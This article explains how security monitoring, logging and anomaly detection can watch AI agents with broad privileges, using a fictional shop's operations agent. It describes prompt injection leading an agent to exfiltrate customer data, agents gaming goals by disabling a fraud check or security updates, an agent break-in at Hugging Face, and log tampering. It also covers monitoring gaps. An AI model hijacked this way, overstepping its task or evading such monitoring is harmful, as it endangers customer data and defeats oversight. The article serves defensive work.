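# Security monitoring and anomaly detection as safeguards for AI agents with broad privileges

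## What security monitoring is, and why AI agents with wide access are hard to watch

Security monitoring means recording what happens in an organisation's computer systems and searching those records for signs of harm. It was developed around threats from people, such as an outsider who logs in with a stolen password or an employee who copies the client list in the week before resigning. Organisations now also have to apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a company's software interfaces. An agent that goes wrong may delete a server, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would.

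An agent works in a loop. A user states a goal, and the model chooses a tool and fills in the details of the call. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of perception, reasoning and action that repeats until the agent reaches its objective. A trace is the ordered record of one run, including the inputs, the tool calls, the results and, where the organisation keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

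A fictional online shop runs an operations agent. Engineers send it requests in a chat channel, such as finding out why the checkout page has slowed down and fixing it. A privilege is a permission to read, change or run something, and the agent has four: it can read the customer database, edit the shop's code, change the settings of the cloud servers that run the shop, and send requests to addresses outside the company. Each is there for a good reason, since a slow checkout may come from the database, the code, an undersized server or the outside payment firm, but few requests need all four. An agent has broad privileges when its permissions reach well beyond its current task, so the operations agent has broad privileges for almost every request it handles.

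Smaller tools have the same problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. In the survey, 41% reported agents for infrastructure or IT operations, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though most of that 74% agreed only "somewhat". Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The survey recorded professionals' beliefs and did not count the permissions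 agents had.

### How an agent gets its permissions

The tidiest arrangement is to give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Whoever sets up the account lists what the program may do, and each recorded action carries the program's name. The shop's operations agent has a service account called "ops-agent".

An agent may instead use access delegated by a user. For example, an employee may let it read her calendar or file her invoices within her own permissions. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it exercises on someone else's behalf, and recommends that credentials for delegated access name both the agent and that person. But South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that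 agents' actions are often indistinguishable from the user's own, which leaves a gap in accountability.

Another difficulty is the shared key, a string of characters that works for any program that presents it. Several agents and a few old scripts may all use the same one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Strata survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase* reports that 44% of respondents used or planned to use static keys for their agents, meaning keys that stay the same until someone replaces them. If someone steals such a key, the thief's actions appear in the records under the agent's name.

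Many organisations use several of these arrangements at once. When Baron asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% of respondents named an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% the identity of a human user. Acting under a human user's identity damages monitoring the most. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a failure scenario in which an agent changes production settings with an engineer's reused credentials and leaves only ambiguous logs, so investigators must first find out whether the engineer made the change.

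The extent of this confusion is less certain than the headlines suggest. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's press release for Baron's survey, relies on a figure of 68%, which counts everyone who did not claim to distinguish agents from humans "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, though most of them agreed only somewhat. Perhaps many organisations can work out who acted if they take the trouble, but cannot tell at a glance, which matters a good deal for monitoring.

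### Preventive and detective controls

Security staff call any safeguard a control. A preventive control stops an action before it happens, as when a database refuses a request because the account lacks permission. A detective control detects an action during or after it, for example by alerting someone that an account has just read the whole customer table. Lists such as *Types of Security Controls* (2020) add other types, including corrective controls, which restore a system after damage. According to O'Reilly's *Comparing the Classes of Controls*, many controls combine several types. For example, refusing a request prevents the action, and the record of the refusal may be the first sign that something is wrong.

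Broad privileges shift the burden from prevention to detection. A permission check tests whether an account may take an action, and for the operations agent the answer is nearly always yes. Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them, but this is hard to apply in full to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions an agent will need to take. Detective controls have to cover whatever access remains after an organisation has trimmed what it can.

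Those controls form a chain that begins with telemetry, the records systems produce about their activity. A log is a file or stream of these records in time order. One line might record that the account "ops-agent" read a certain table at 14:02. An alert is a message that a rule or model raises when the logs contain something that deserves attention, such as three failed logins from one machine within a minute. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers logs from many sources, links related entries and raises alerts based on the combination. Two analysts at the research firm Gartner introduced the name in 2005. The alerts go to the security operations centre, the team that investigates them and decides how to respond.

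Behaviour analytics adds a baseline, a model of normal behaviour, and compares new behaviour with it. It can raise an alert when an employee who seldom copies files suddenly copies thousands, even though no rule forbids copying. Anomaly detection means flagging behaviour because it departs from a baseline, rather than because it matches a known bad pattern.

These methods come from two older lines of work, intrusion detection and the study of insider threats. Intrusion detection looks for outsiders who have broken in, while insider-threat work looks for people who misuse legitimate access. The latter grew in part out of auditing criteria that working groups began to draft in the late 1970s. An agent is more like an insider than an intruder because it already holds valid credentials. Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ makes this comparison in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between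 an attacker and an internal AI agent*. He recommends "all of the usual insider things", including checking whether the agent reaches for unusual resources and whether its operations make sense for its role. These checks are useful, but they depend on the agent having a settled role and settled habits, and the operations agent's are less settled than an accountant's.

### Three routes to harm with valid credentials

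An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives its instructions and its material as one body of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises product reviews and finds hidden text on a page claiming that the user has authorised a payment to the page's creator. At the online shop, the text might sit in a customer's complaint that the operations agent opens while investigating the slow checkout. The agent would then read some customer records and send them to an outside address. The log would contain a database read and an outbound request, both from the right account and within its permissions.

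Chu (2026) states in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that authorised actions can combine to cause harm even when no single action is harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's access to contracts and payments. No alert fires, and because the system performs each action under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and delay detection.

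An agent can also do harm by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose an engineer asks the operations agent to remove the old test servers, and it misreads a name and removes a live one. The deletion looks routine in the log because the account deletes servers every week. The command returns no error because it was a valid request to the cloud provider. Ordinary software tends to fail more visibly. Zhang and colleagues write that its failures have explicit symptoms and well-defined diagnostic signatures, whereas the failures of language models depend on context and are hard to capture with standard measures.

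The remaining route is overstepping, where the agent pursues its assigned goal by means that nobody approved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the behaviour meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The operations agent might speed up the checkout by switching off the fraud check that slows it down. The log would show a settings change by an account that is meant to change settings. The complaint about the slow page would also go away, so the one measurement people are watching would improve. Overstepping can go much further, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

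Real cases will not always fit one route. In another invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to, even when the person asking belongs to no privileged group. This case involves an attacker but no hidden text, since he asks the agent directly. Each route calls for a different response (finding the poisoned content, restoring the server or withdrawing a permission), but the log lines can be identical. Baker similarly told IT Brew that an outside attacker working through an AI agent might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He works for a vendor and offers no measurements, but his reasoning holds wherever the attacker and the company's agent use the same account and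 tools.

### What separates an agent from a human user

If agents behaved like employees, decades of insider-threat work would carry over with little change. Several differences get in the way.

The most obvious difficulty is speed. An agent can complete a long series of tool calls in the minutes an analyst may need to open and understand an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent processes can outpace human monitoring, so that malicious behaviour or errors go unnoticed. Agents also work round the clock, which removes one of the simplest signals defenders have. A login from the accounts department at three in the morning deserves a look, whereas activity at that hour on an operations agent's account means only that somebody scheduled a job. Location rules have a similar problem. A common one raises an alert when a user appears in two distant cities within minutes, which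 may be normal for a program that runs in several data centres.

Many agents are short-lived. In the Coalition for Secure AI's description, a copy starts, does one job and disappears, and it may start further agents along the way. The group recommends giving each running copy its own identity, so that actions in the records can be traced to the exact copy that took them. This helps with attribution but makes behaviour analytics harder, because an identity that exists for ten minutes has no history to compare with. A possible solution is to build a baseline for each type of agent rather than each copy. The coalition's scheme would allow this, since it derives each copy's identity from a description of the agent's code, configuration and policy.

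Even a long history would help less with an agent than with a person, because an agent can respond to the same request with different actions on different days. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the text it is given, and changes in its environment. On Monday the operations agent may trace the slow checkout to a database query, and on Tuesday it may answer the same complaint by rewriting code and enlarging a server. Both responses are reasonable, but a baseline loose enough to allow both will also allow many unreasonable actions, while a strict one will raise alerts about ordinary work.

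The last difference is that an agent's actions may not match what the user asked for. South contrasts agents with conventional software, where clicks and forms amount to a clear and auditable grant of intent. The record of a person clicking "delete", for example, is fair evidence of what she meant. An agent receives something looser, such as a forwarded email thread with a one-line instruction, and has to work out what the user wants and how much authority the request conveys. An action in the log therefore no longer represents a human decision. If an engineer writes "sort out the checkout problem" and the operations agent then reads 40,000 customer records, this might be a sensible search for a faulty entry, a blunder or the start of a theft. To decide which, an analyst needs the engineer's message, the complaint the agent had just opened and the record of the database read, which many organisations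 keep in three different systems.

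## How an agent's activity becomes logs and rule-based alerts

While the operations agent looks into a slow checkout, several systems record parts of its work. The cloud provider records requests from the account "ops-agent", a sensor on the agent's machine records the commands it runs, and network equipment records the connections it opens. The software around the model may also keep the prompts and tool calls.

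### Where the records come from

An identity log records sign-ins and the issuing of credentials. A cloud audit log records requests to the provider's services, including the account, the action, the time, the network address and whether the provider allowed the request. An advantage of both is that the provider writes them on its own systems, not on the agent's machine. Elastic, a company that sells security software, publishes detection rules for such logs. One rule raises an alert when the same access token is used from several network addresses, and another when an account fetches many stored secrets in quick succession.

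Cloud providers tend to log changes by default but leave detailed logging of reads off, because reads are so numerous and storage costs money. If an organisation never turned on read logging, its audit log would include the operations agent enlarging a server but not reading the customer database. Even a complete audit log doesn't record why the agent made a request.

A host sensor is a program that records which processes start on a machine, what started them, which files they open and which connections they make. It gives the most detailed view of an agent with a shell, since one command can start dozens of further processes. But it covers only the machine it runs on. If the operations agent deletes a server by sending a request to the cloud provider, the sensor records little more than an encrypted connection, and the deletion appears only in the audit log. Elastic advises pairing the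 two sources, because host records can show a process collecting credentials and audit logs can show someone using them.

Network records list the addresses a machine contacted, when it did so and how much data it sent. They help spot a destination that nobody in the organisation has contacted before. But encryption usually hides the content, so 38 megabytes sent to an unfamiliar address could be a customer list or a set of test images. The records also tend to identify a machine rather than an agent, so when several agents share a machine, they may not show which one made the connection.

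Agent traces fill many of these gaps. Of these sources, only the trace can show that the agent opened a customer's complaint containing hidden instructions just before it read the customer table. Zhang and colleagues propose recording the identifier, source, age and hash of every document an agent retrieves (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, which changes if the text changes). They also suggest checking tool results for unexpected fields, oversized text, and wording that reads like an instruction where the tool should return only data. These proposals come from a position paper and have not been tested as detectors.

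A trace records what passes between the model and its tools, but little of what happens inside a tool. If the agent runs a script, the trace holds the command and the printed output, but the files the script changed may appear only in the host sensor's records. The model's written reasoning can help an analyst understand why the agent chose an action, but it is weaker evidence than the tool calls because it may omit or misstate what drove the choice. It is also often missing from the trace. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that standard agent traces do not expose a model's private reasoning.

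### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

Traces are most useful when every system writes them in the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for telemetry, set up a group for generative AI in April 2024. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by the database vendor Greptime, describes how the group's work grew from single model calls to whole agent runs.

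The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a reference to the operation that caused it. An agent run becomes a tree of spans, with a span for the whole run at the top and spans for model calls and tool calls beneath it. They all share a trace ID, so an analyst who finds one suspicious tool call can retrieve the rest of the run.

Many agents call tools on other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. According to Greptime, such a call used to produce two unlinked traces, one from the agent and one from the tool's server, instead of a single tree. Version 1.39 of the conventions addressed this by having the agent send its trace ID with the request and the server attach that ID to its own span. This works only if both sides support it, and the server may belong to a different company.

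The default settings leave out much of what a security team needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name and the ID of the call, but makes the arguments and results opt-in. With these defaults, the trace would show that the operations agent used its database tool at 14:10, but not which table it read or how many rows came back. Under the same conventions, tracing software should not capture prompts and model outputs unless the user opts in.

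The conventions are also unfinished. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names have changed before. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider, but existing software kept sending the old name by default. A detection rule that depends on a renamed field may stop matching without an error message, so security teams should test their rules after each update.

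Support is growing, however. According to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can send telemetry through OpenTelemetry and automatically fills in many of the fields, including the conversation, the model and the tool name.

### Tying an event to its cause

Attribution means working out which agent caused an event, for which user, and during which task. Shared keys and delegated access obscure the agent and the user, so the record has to identify both.

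Sub-agents add steps between an engineer's message and the logged action. Suppose the operations agent starts a helper agent to search the database. The database log identifies the helper, although no engineer messaged it directly. The helper's record needs the ID of the parent run (the run that started it) so that an analyst can trace the search back to the engineer's message.

Network records from short-lived agents are hard to trace to a particular run because systems reuse network addresses. An address may belong to one copy of the agent at 14:16 and to another at 14:40. To match a record to a run, the organisation has to keep a list of which copy held which address, and when.

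OpenTelemetry supplies some of the necessary fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an agent's ID, name and version, along with an ID for the conversation. In April 2026 its tables had no field for the user or the task. The separate table for tool calls had no field for the agent, so an analyst who starts from a tool call has to follow the trace up to the parent span to find it. Organisations can add fields of their own. The shop might record one database read like this:

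| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:10:40 UTC |
| Action | Read from the table "customers" |
| Outcome | Allowed, 40,000 rows |
| Credential | Service account "ops-agent" |
| Agent and version | Operations agent, 3.2 |
| Agent copy | ops-agent-0417 |
| User | M. Keller, engineer |
| Task | Ticket 2231, "Checkout slow since noon" |
| Run (trace ID) | B |
| Parent run | None, the user started this run |
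| Tool call | query_database, call 12 |
| Arguments and result | Link to restricted storage |

Without the fields for the agent copy, user, task and run, this query could be traced only to "ops-agent". The software around the model should fill in these fields from its own session data, because a hijacked or confused agent could enter the wrong user or invent a task.

The run ID also has to reach the other systems. Some databases let a program label its session with an identifier such as the run ID, and the label then appears in the database's own log. Where that isn't possible, the security team has to match the database record to the trace by account and time, and may be unable to separate overlapping runs.

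### Protecting the records

An agent with broad privileges may be able to change the logs about itself, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical case of a patching agent that deletes firewall logs. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry among the threats to applications built on language models. The usual protection is append-only storage, which accepts new records but blocks changes to existing ones, including deletion, before a set date. This storage should be in a separate cloud account with its own administrators, and the agent should have no credentials that can open it. Records should also be moved off the agent's own machine quickly, because the agent can reach them while they are there.

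Some systems also chain their records with hashes. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the records and H is the function that computes a hash, each record gets the value

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

which depends on the record itself and on the hash before it. If someone later alters record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone must keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because a person with full control of the store could otherwise recompute the whole chain. Chaining shows only that someone changed a record after it entered the chain. It cannot reveal a record that was false from the start.

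Missing records are probably more common than forged ones. A team may start a new agent and forget to connect its logs, or an update may break the connection. To detect these gaps, the team can compare the list of agents with the list of sources that have sent records in the past hour, and raise an alert when a busy source stops sending them.

Engineers who use traces to measure speed may sample them, keeping only one in ten to save money, because a tenth still gives good averages. But the trace of a single harmful run then has a 90% chance of being discarded. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software can still save the content of each model call by sending it to separate storage, whether or not sampling keeps the span.

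Organisations also have to decide how long to keep the records. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a document during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. If the organisation deletes its logs after 14 days, an analyst investigating the change will find no record of the document.

Keeping prompts, however, creates a privacy risk. The operations agent's traces would contain customers' complaints, rows from the customer database, and occasionally a password that an engineer pasted into the chat. A full archive would be a second copy of the shop's most sensitive data, open to everyone who can read traces. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For production systems with sensitive data or a high volume of records, it recommends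 storing the content elsewhere and placing only a reference in the trace, as in the shop's record above. The shop could then keep the events for a year but the content for only two months, and limit access to the content to a few investigators. Automatically removing names and card numbers also helps, although it may delete details that would have shown what an attacker took.

### From scattered records to one alert

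A SIEM turns these separate records into alerts in several steps, starting with collection. Small programs called forwarders send records from each source to the SIEM, often in batches, so a record may arrive seconds or minutes after the event it describes.

The SIEM then normalises the records, converting them to the same field names and time zone so that a rule can compare values from different sources. Before this step, the same account may appear under "user" in the database log and "principal" in the cloud audit log, and one source may use local time while another uses UTC.

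Enrichment adds facts that the original record lacks. For the database read, the SIEM might add that the "customers" table holds personal data. If a network record identifies a machine only by its address, the SIEM can look up the address in the list of agent copies and add that it belonged to run B at the time. It can also check whether the agent has contacted the destination before.

Correlation links events that share a value, such as a run ID, and fall within a set period. The SIEM should use the times when events happened rather than when their records arrived. If the network log runs four minutes late, a rule based on arrival times could miss a real match or link two events that happened further apart than the rule allows.

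When the linked events satisfy a rule, the SIEM raises an alert with a severity and the events attached, and adds it to the analysts' queue. It should also group repeated alerts, so that a run that uploads 200 files produces one alert rather than 200.

### A rule for the operations agent

The shop worries that a hijacked operations agent could copy its customer list to an outside address. A correlation rule can look for a bulk read followed by an upload:

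```
WHEN  ops-agent uploads data to a destination
IF    no ops-agent run has contacted that destination
      in the past 90 days
AND   the same run read 1,000 or more customer records in total
      during the 10 minutes before the upload
THEN  raise a high-severity alert
      and attach the reads, the upload and the run's trace
```

The test for a new destination is a simple look-up in a list, not a statistical baseline. The figures of 90 days, 1,000 records and 10 minutes are guesses that the shop would adjust with experience. The following log covers half an hour, during which four runs of the agent were active:

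| Time | Run | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | A | Reads 12 customer records |
| 14:03:30 | A | Uploads to the payment firm (known) |
| 14:10:40 | B | Reads 40,000 customer records |
| 14:16:55 | B | Uploads to an address new to the agent |
| 14:20:00 | C | Reads 18,000 customer records |
| 14:21:15 | D | Uploads to an address new to the agent |
| 14:33:00 | C | Uploads to an address new to the agent |

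The rule raises one alert, at 14:16:55, because Run B sent data to a new destination 6 minutes and 15 seconds after it read 40,000 records. Run A does not trigger it because it read few records and used a known destination. Run D read no customer records. Run C read many, but its upload came 13 minutes later, outside the window.

If the records lacked run IDs, the SIEM could match events only by account name. It would still raise the alert about run B, but it would also join run C's read at 14:20:00 to run D's upload 75 seconds later and raise an alert about a sequence that no single run performed. An analyst would then have to separate the two runs' records, which all carry the same account name, to determine whether both runs were legitimate or one was harmful.

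If the shop extended the window to 30 minutes, the rule would catch run C, which may have been slow for an innocent reason, such as waiting for a test to finish. But a longer window would also give each run more time to do two unrelated things, so false alerts would become more common. A match also doesn't prove theft. Run B's engineer may have asked the agent to send the records to an email provider the shop had hired that week, in which case the alert would be false even though the rule worked as written.

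In its analysis of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Elastic advises security teams not to rely too heavily on rules that require several events in order. It argues that rules for a single outcome, such as a process reading stored credentials or contacting an unusual destination, stay effective longer. An AI agent can try many variations of a method with little effort, and each may change the order of events. Elastic also recommends keeping the outcome rules on for approved agents' processes, rather than exempting everything a trusted tool does. It matched its rules to public accounts of the break-in afterwards and does not claim complete coverage, so this advice rests on the company's experience rather than a measured comparison.

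For the shop, a single-outcome rule would raise an alert whenever the agent uploaded to a new destination. It would have caught runs B, C and D, and would work even if the database log were missing. It would also raise an alert whenever the shop started using a new supplier. The shop could reasonably run both rules, with low severity for the upload alone and high severity for the full sequence.

### Tripwires

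A tripwire is something that no legitimate task needs, placed where an intruder or a misbehaving agent may find it. A common form is a planted credential, or honeytoken. The shop might leave a key called "payments-admin-backup" in an old settings file. The key grants no access, but the cloud provider logs any attempt to use it, and a one-line rule raises an alert. The rule needs no threshold, time window or information about the agent's usual behavior.

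Tripwires suit agents with broad privileges because they can raise an alert even when no permission check fails. A hijacked agent told to collect credentials may try the decoy key. So may an agent that oversteps, for example one that is denied access while fixing the checkout and looks for another way in. A tripwire is unlikely to help with plain mistakes, since an agent that deletes the wrong server has no reason to touch the key.

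A person seldom opens an old settings file by accident, but an agent searching for the word "checkout" may read every file in the directory, including the one with the planted key. It may then report the key to the engineer or delete it as a security risk. The shop should therefore treat a read of the file as a minor event and reserve the urgent alert for an attempt to use the key.

The shop can also plant data, such as an invented customer whose email address appears nowhere else. A message to that address is strong evidence that someone has copied the customer list. The message may arrive weeks after the theft, and it does not identify the run that caused the theft.

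### Google Cloud's detectors for agents

Google publishes the list of detectors it offers for agents on its own cloud, which shows what a large provider considers worth an alert. The service, Agent Platform Threat Detection, covers agents that customers deploy to Google's Agent Runtime. According to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes*, it launched in November 2025 as Agent Engine Threat Detection, in Preview (a trial stage before general release). The notes up to mid-August 2026 include no announcement of a general release.

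Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists about 35 runtime detectors, which work much like a host sensor inside the agent's container (the isolated environment where it runs). They produce a finding when a known malicious program starts, a command searches for private keys or passwords, or a process deletes data in bulk. Most match a specific behaviour or a list of known threats, but those for Python and Bash scripts use a machine-learning model to evaluate the code. In August 2026 Google added detectors for malicious "skills" (extra capabilities an agent can load).

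A further 14 detectors work mainly from cloud audit logs. These are some of them, with the severity that Google assigns by default:

| Behaviour of the agent or its account | Default severity |
|---|---|
| Saves data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, outside the organisation | High |
| Exports a live database to public or outside storage | High |
| Meets repeated refusals while trying to make changes across several services | Medium |
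| Looks up its own permissions | Low if authorised, high if not |
| Fetches an access token from the cloud's metadata server | Low |
| Scans a network for open ports | Low |

Nine of the 14 always have a default severity of low. This is understandable because programs on Google's cloud routinely fetch tokens from the metadata server, and an alert for each would overwhelm the analysts. But a team that opens only high-severity findings would never see these nine. A correlation rule could help too, for example by raising the severity when the same agent looks up its permissions, fetches a token and scans the network within an hour.

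Google Cloud also has detectors for AI services in general. They flag events such as activity by a long-dormant service account or use of a service from a new part of the world.

How well the list fits depends on the agent. The detector for repeated refusals is most useful when an agent has narrow permissions and soon reaches their limits. The shop's operations agent has such wide access that it would meet few refusals even while doing harm. Another detector produces a finding when someone starts a compiler in the container, which a coding agent may do many times a day. The exports in the table match the theft that the shop fears. But if the agent mistakenly deleted a live server through an ordinary request to the provider, or switched off the fraud check, its action would match none of the descriptions.

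Like other telemetry, the service has gaps in coverage. Its monitoring process can take up to a minute to start, so a short-lived agent may finish its work first. Google keeps the collected data in memory and stores nothing unless the analysis produces a finding. This limits the loss of privacy, but an analyst who becomes suspicious a week later cannot retrieve that data and needs the organisation's own logs. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection* explains that administrators can switch the service on or off for an organisation, folder or project, so one project can lack it while the rest have it.

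### What rules cannot catch

People can only write rules for harms they have thought of. The shop wrote its upload rule because theft of customer data is a familiar threat, and Google's runtime detectors mostly look for techniques that human attackers already use. Agents may cause harm in ways that have little precedent. Chu's survey gives a rough idea of how far defences lag. It sorts 116 research papers on agent security by the part of the agent involved and the time over which an attack unfolds. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven already had documented attacks. One person did the sorting, and the survey leaves out defences that companies use but don't publish, so the real gap may be smaller.

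After an incident, a security team can add the missing rule. Once the operations agent has switched off the fraud check to speed up the checkout, the shop will want an alert whenever that setting changes. But that rule covers only one setting, and the agent can change hundreds of others, usually for good reasons. An alert for every change would give the analysts too many routine changes to review.

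Harm made up of permitted steps is even harder to detect, because the steps may happen in different runs. Suppose an engineer asks the agent on Monday for a summary of customer complaints, and the agent saves a working file with names and addresses in a shared folder. On Thursday another engineer asks it to let an outside designer see the shop's product photographs, and it makes the same folder public. Each run did roughly what the engineer wanted. The upload rule would not match, because no single run both read the records and sent them out.

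Writing rules for such combinations soon becomes impractical. If the shop's agents can take 50 kinds of action, there are 2,500 possible sequences of two actions and 125,000 of three, even without distinguishing which file or server each action affects. Nearly all of these sequences are harmless most of the time, and whether a particular one does damage may depend on a detail the log doesn't record, such as what else was in the folder.

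## How anomaly detection builds and uses a baseline of agent behaviour

Anomaly detection compares behaviour with a baseline, so nobody has to list every harmful combination of actions. Dorothy Denning described the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal even new kinds of break-in.

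Denning's model, now almost forty years old, keeps a profile of each user's past activity. When a new audit record arrives, the software finds the matching profile, compares the record with it, reports an anomaly if the two differ too much, and updates the profile. None of these steps depends on the type of computer or the type of attack, so a security team can apply them to an AI agent.

### From trace to score

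The team first chooses features, which are properties of behaviour that software can measure. Denning proposed counts of events, the time between events, and the amount of a resource used. For the shop's operations agent, useful features include how many customer records it reads in an hour, how much data it sends out, which destinations it contacts, and which tools it calls and in what order. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, adds the level of privilege an agent normally exercises. This feature is useful for an agent with broad privileges because it can reveal when the agent first uses a permission it has held for months.

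The choice of features limits which anomalies the team can detect. A baseline built only from record reads will not reveal that the agent switched off a fraud check, however carefully the team fits it.

Next, the team fits the baseline to past data. Suppose the shop counts customer-record reads for every hour over three months and finds a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far the hourly counts typically lie from the mean. The simplest way to score a new hour with x reads is

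z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

which gives the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The team then sets a threshold. If it chooses 3, the system raises an alert above 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 reads an hour.

| Hour | Records read | z | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 48 | 0.8 | No |
| Ordinary work plus a slow theft | 65 | 2.5 | No |
| Legitimate monthly job | 200 | 16 | Yes |

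The score is wrong for both the hour of the theft, which falls within the agent's normal range, and the hour of the legitimate monthly job, which falls far outside it.

Lowering the threshold to 2.4 would catch the theft, since the limit would then be 64 reads. But if the counts follow a bell curve, ordinary activity exceeds a threshold of 3 in about one hour in 740 and a threshold of 2.4 in about one in 120, so false alerts would become six times as common. Real counts often include more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Denning therefore relied on a weaker guarantee that holds for any distribution, under which at most 1/d² of the values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean. For a threshold of 3, up to one hour in nine could lie that far from the mean.

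A longer time window works better against the slow theft. Over 24 hours the agent would normally read 960 records. If the hours are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is 10 × √24, or about 49. A full day at 65 reads an hour comes to 1,560 records, which scores about 12. The true score would be lower because hours are not independent; a busy morning tends to lead to a busy afternoon. The theft would probably still stand out. However, the alert may come a day late. A team can run both hourly and daily scores, since they detect different things.

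Some features are also easier to interpret together. Sixty-five reads may be normal in an hour with ten open tickets but odd in an hour with one. Denning's model allowed for this with measures that combine several features. A simple one for the shop would be the number of reads per ticket.

### Using the order and meaning of calls

Counts don't capture the order of steps, but another of Denning's models does, by estimating how often each step follows another. The shop might find that after reading customer records, the operations agent reads more of them 70% of the time, edits code 29% of the time and uploads data to an outside address 1% of the time. A common score for a step is −log₂ of its probability, which is larger for rarer steps. Another read would score 0.5, and an upload 6.6. The average score per step shows how unusual the whole run was.

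This method can detect calls made in an unusual order, even when each call is common. But it treats an upload to the payment firm and an upload to a stranger as the same step, unless the team splits "upload" into several kinds. Splitting every action like this soon leaves too few past examples of each kind.

Software can instead compare the content of the calls. It converts the arguments and results of a call into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The main experiment in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 sessions in which someone had manipulated the inputs or outputs of the agent's tools. Detectors given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, reached an AUROC of about 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher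 score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With embeddings, the AUROC rose above 0.89, and the best method reached 0.975.

The detectors in that comparison learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless sessions, so the result is about the value of content rather than baselines. The attacks also all targeted one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so some of the improvement may come from recognising that model's style. Still, the advantage of content over metadata is what one would expect, because a hijacked agent uses its normal tools on the wrong data. An organisation that records tool names but not arguments, as OpenTelemetry does by default, therefore leaves out much of the data a good detector needs.

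### TraceAegis

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses both the order and the meaning of an agent's tool calls. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, designed it to work without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It needs only the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

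The main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of recognised symptoms, asks which departments are suitable, and then gets a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. A detector that stored whole sequences would treat the two orders as separate patterns, and patients with three or four problems would produce many more.

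TraceAegis therefore arranges the tools in levels. It first places each tool at the earliest position where it appears in any normal trace. It then adjusts the levels until they agree across all traces, and when a tool moves, it rechecks every trace containing that tool. In the hospital example, the symptom list is on level 1, the department recommendation on level 2, and all the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level can swap places. TraceAegis can then split each trace into short execution units with one tool per level, such as symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics.

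In the second stage, a language model reads each unit and writes a rule stating the conditions that led to the final action, for instance that knee pain led to an orthopaedic visit. It then merges the rules from units that use the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for an orthopaedic visit.

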